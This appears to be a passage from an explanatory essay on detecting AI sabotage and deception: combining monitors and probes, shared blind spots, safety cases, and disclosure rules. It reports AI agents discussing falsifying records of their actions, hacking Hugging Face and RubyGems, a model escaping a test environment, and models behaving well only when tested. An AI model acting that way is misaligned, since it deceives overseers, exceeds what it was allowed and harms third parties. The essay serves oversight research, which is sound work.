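Whether the AI misleads by habit, like the dog, or by design, like the poker player, matters somewhat less to the operators. If it calls a remote connection a maintenance port, the false label does the same damage either way. The operators could use a detector for any statement that the AI internally represents as false. That target is broader and has more examples, although role-play and changing beliefs complicate those examples too.

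In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that no current model deceived strategically in natural settings. That is harder to believe after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents discussed how to falsify the record of their actions. But investigators know about that discussion because the agents wrote it down, so it doesn't help test a detector for deception that models don't write down.

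### Two methods that miss the same things

If no single method is good enough, several can be combined, but the benefit depends on how many misses they share. Suppose a monitor and a probe each miss 100 out of 1,000 sabotaged plans. If their misses are unrelated, the probe will catch 90 of the 100 that the monitor missed, and only 10 plans, or 1%, will get past both. If half of each method's misses are shared, 50 plans, or 5%, will get past both, so adding the second method halves the number of misses instead of reducing it by a factor of ten.

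If the sabotage in those 50 is too well hidden for any available method, the operators could add a third and fourth inspection and still miss 5%.

Even methods that learned from different examples can miss the same problems, for instance if an AI recognises that it is being tested and behaves well under every method. AuditBench offers some evidence that different methods fail together. Its secrecy training taught models not to reveal their behaviour in what they said, but the gains from reading activations also failed to carry over to models given the stricter version of that training. On those models, some tools that had helped with easier models made the auditor perform worse.

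How the operators combine the methods also matters. If they investigate whenever either method raises an alarm, they miss less sabotage but get more false alarms. To save money, they might instead send a plan to the expensive monitor only if a cheap probe has flagged it. Both methods then have to catch the sabotage, so if each has 90% recall and their misses are unrelated, their combined recall is only 81%. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Such layers can raise or lower recall, depending on how much the later ones check that the earlier ones didn't flag.

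The operators could estimate how much the two methods' failures overlap by running both on the same 100 invented cases of sabotage. If each method missed ten cases and the failures were unrelated, about one case would get past both. Five shared misses, half of each method's total, would reveal an obvious overlap. Even if the test found little overlap, real sabotage could still defeat both methods in a way that the invented cases did not.

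In *Loss of Oversight*, published by UK AISI in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend that developers keep their most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they can serve as an independent check. They add that these sources should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones developers do train against. In a note for other researchers, Taylor asks for more work on which monitoring methods are likely to fail together.

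### One plan that can't be undone

A miss matters much less if somebody can repair the damage. In the earlier example of 10,000 agent tasks a week, ten of them sabotage, a monitor with 90% recall will miss about one a week. That may be acceptable if the worst result is that staff have to restore some files from a backup. Each miss that staff later discover also gives them a real case to test the monitor on, so they gradually learn its recall.

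The rewrite gives them no such opportunity, because they approve it once. Suppose it would save $1 billion in outages and repairs, but successful sabotage would cause $200 billion in damage. On average, the operators gain by approving it only if the chance of sabotage is below about 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If the chance is 10% before any inspection, and each method flags 1% of honest plans, their position after a clean result is:

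| Inspection | Sabotaged plans missed | Chance of sabotage after a clean result | Below 0.5%? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| One method | 10% | 1.1% | No |
| Two methods, half their misses shared | 5% | 0.56% | No |
| Two methods, unrelated misses | 1% | 0.11% | Yes |

The decision depends on whether the two methods miss the same cases of sabotage, which is one of the hardest things for the operators to find out. This reasoning also covers only sabotage, and the plan could contain an honest mistake. If there is a 5% chance that it contains one that would do as much damage as sabotage, the operators should reject the rewrite even if a perfect search finds no bad aims, unless surveys and trials can make such a mistake much less likely.

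METR suggests that measuring how well monitors perform could help determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind. Operators could also use these measurements to tell when monitoring isn't enough and they need to change the plan instead.

It may be easier to make the plan reversible than to find a nearly perfect inspection. Suppose the operators keep the old control software running alongside the new, ready to take over within minutes, and this reduces the damage from sabotage to $20 billion. They could then accept an almost 5% chance of sabotage, and one method with 90% recall would be enough. The first regions to switch would also reveal many of the honest errors. The backup helps only if the new software can't interfere with it and no fault stays dormant until the operators have retired it. They would therefore have good reason to inspect the few steps that affect the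 backup far more thoroughly than the rest.

### Safety cases and their expiry dates

Developers of advanced AI have started to use safety cases to record how much they rely on inspection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. The practice comes from safety-critical industries.

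OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

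In a November study, OpenAI called monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases. The study also led it to expect smarter models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought. OpenAI notes that monitoring can also use actions and activations. But a safety case that depends on the chain of thought will weaken as models become harder to monitor this way, unless these other sources improve quickly enough to compensate.

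Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-governmental organisations and universities about this problem. They identified more than twenty ways in which people's ability to oversee AI could deteriorate. Monitors that see only an AI's actions provide a minimum level of oversight, which is useful when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Methods that read activations are promising, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses in other forms of oversight.

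Taylor and colleagues warn that safety arguments can "silently expire". For example, the company that supplies the grid AI might measure a monitor's recall at 90% in January and put the figure in its safety case. In June it replaces the AI with a more capable one that writes down less of its reasoning. If nobody repeats the test, the 90% figure will stay in the safety case even though it may no longer be accurate. They want developers to specify which properties of a model their safety claims depend on, keep measuring those properties, and forecast whether they will last.

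The experts disagreed about some of the evidence that safety cases use, including whether a model's good behavior in a staged temptation means anything. Taylor's own view, not UK AISI's, is that oversight in May was "Not great, not terrible". People could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, but Taylor thought future cases might be harder to catch.

UK AISI's December 2026 primer lists critical national infrastructure, which would include a power grid, among the high-stakes settings where people may use AI agents. It also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that people don't yet understand their effectiveness and limits well.

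A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in the result. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test their claims. The company would have to show, among other things, that its monitors cover every internal use of its models, would detect an agent operating without permission, and can be trusted. The last requirement matters because companies often build monitors from their own internal models. Coverage also matters. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring could not catch the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it wasn't running on them. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of embedded evaluation with OpenAI.

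### What developers should disclose

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, calls chain-of-thought monitoring one layer of defence among several. It recommends that developers test how monitorable their models are, publish the scores, and use them when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. For example, a developer might give up a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

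These are preferences rather than commitments. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that other considerations may override them, and that supervising a model's reasoning could turn out to be right even if it makes the model harder to monitor.

It doesn't recommend publishing the reasoning, because public attention would give companies a reason to make that reasoning look nice. This is sensible, but it leaves outsiders dependent on a score they can't check. Embedded evaluators could avoid most of this problem by seeing the reasoning without publishing it.

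Some disclosure is becoming more formal. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI. A regulator would receive the information even if the public did not. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*.

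A regulator can learn from a filing how readable a model is, but the filing doesn't by itself require the developer to keep it readable. Deciding whether anyone should require that is harder, because companies would have to give something up.

### Capability and scrutability

In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI companies must not make their systems more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. They point to the attacks by AI agents in 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in and a May attack on the software service RubyGems, which independent researchers traced to OpenAI agents only months later. Google's Gemini also broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

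O'Keefe and Winter are concerned with accountability as well as prevention. The Hugging Face investigation shows why readable reasoning matters for accountability, because it found that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. If the grid rewrite caused a blackout, a court might want to know whether step 2,317 was sabotage or a mistake, and whether the company that supplied the AI could have known. If the AI had written no reasoning about that step, it might be impossible to answer either question.

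A model can become better behaved and harder to check at the same time. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes both trends as running at full speed, with nobody clearly responsible for making sure the right one wins. Constantin reports that Pachocki has warned of a race into unmonitorability. Companies could enter such a race without wanting unreadable models, because silent reasoning might make models cheaper or better.

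This is also the main argument against expecting any one company to hold back. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's position that a company can lose ground to competitors if it alone restrains itself. If that happened often enough, the companies that cared least about readability would make the most capable models, and the grid operators might buy one of them.

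Competition therefore gives a company good reason not to act alone, but little reason to oppose rules that apply to everyone. OpenAI itself proposes shared rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before taking AI past each agreed threshold. It wants the first check to focus on monitorability and suggests perplexity as one measure of when a model has reached a threshold. That measure fits its finding that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing out their steps.

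Buyers could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of readable models. If grid operators and other large customers bought only AI planners whose reasoning independent evaluators could inspect, readable models would have a commercial advantage in at least those markets.

OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and what a developer would have to do to pass the check. The second question may be harder. The same monitor can miss 0.2% of attacks in one test and 23% in another, so a company that chooses its own test cases can pass almost any standard. A shared rule would have to specify who writes the test cases.
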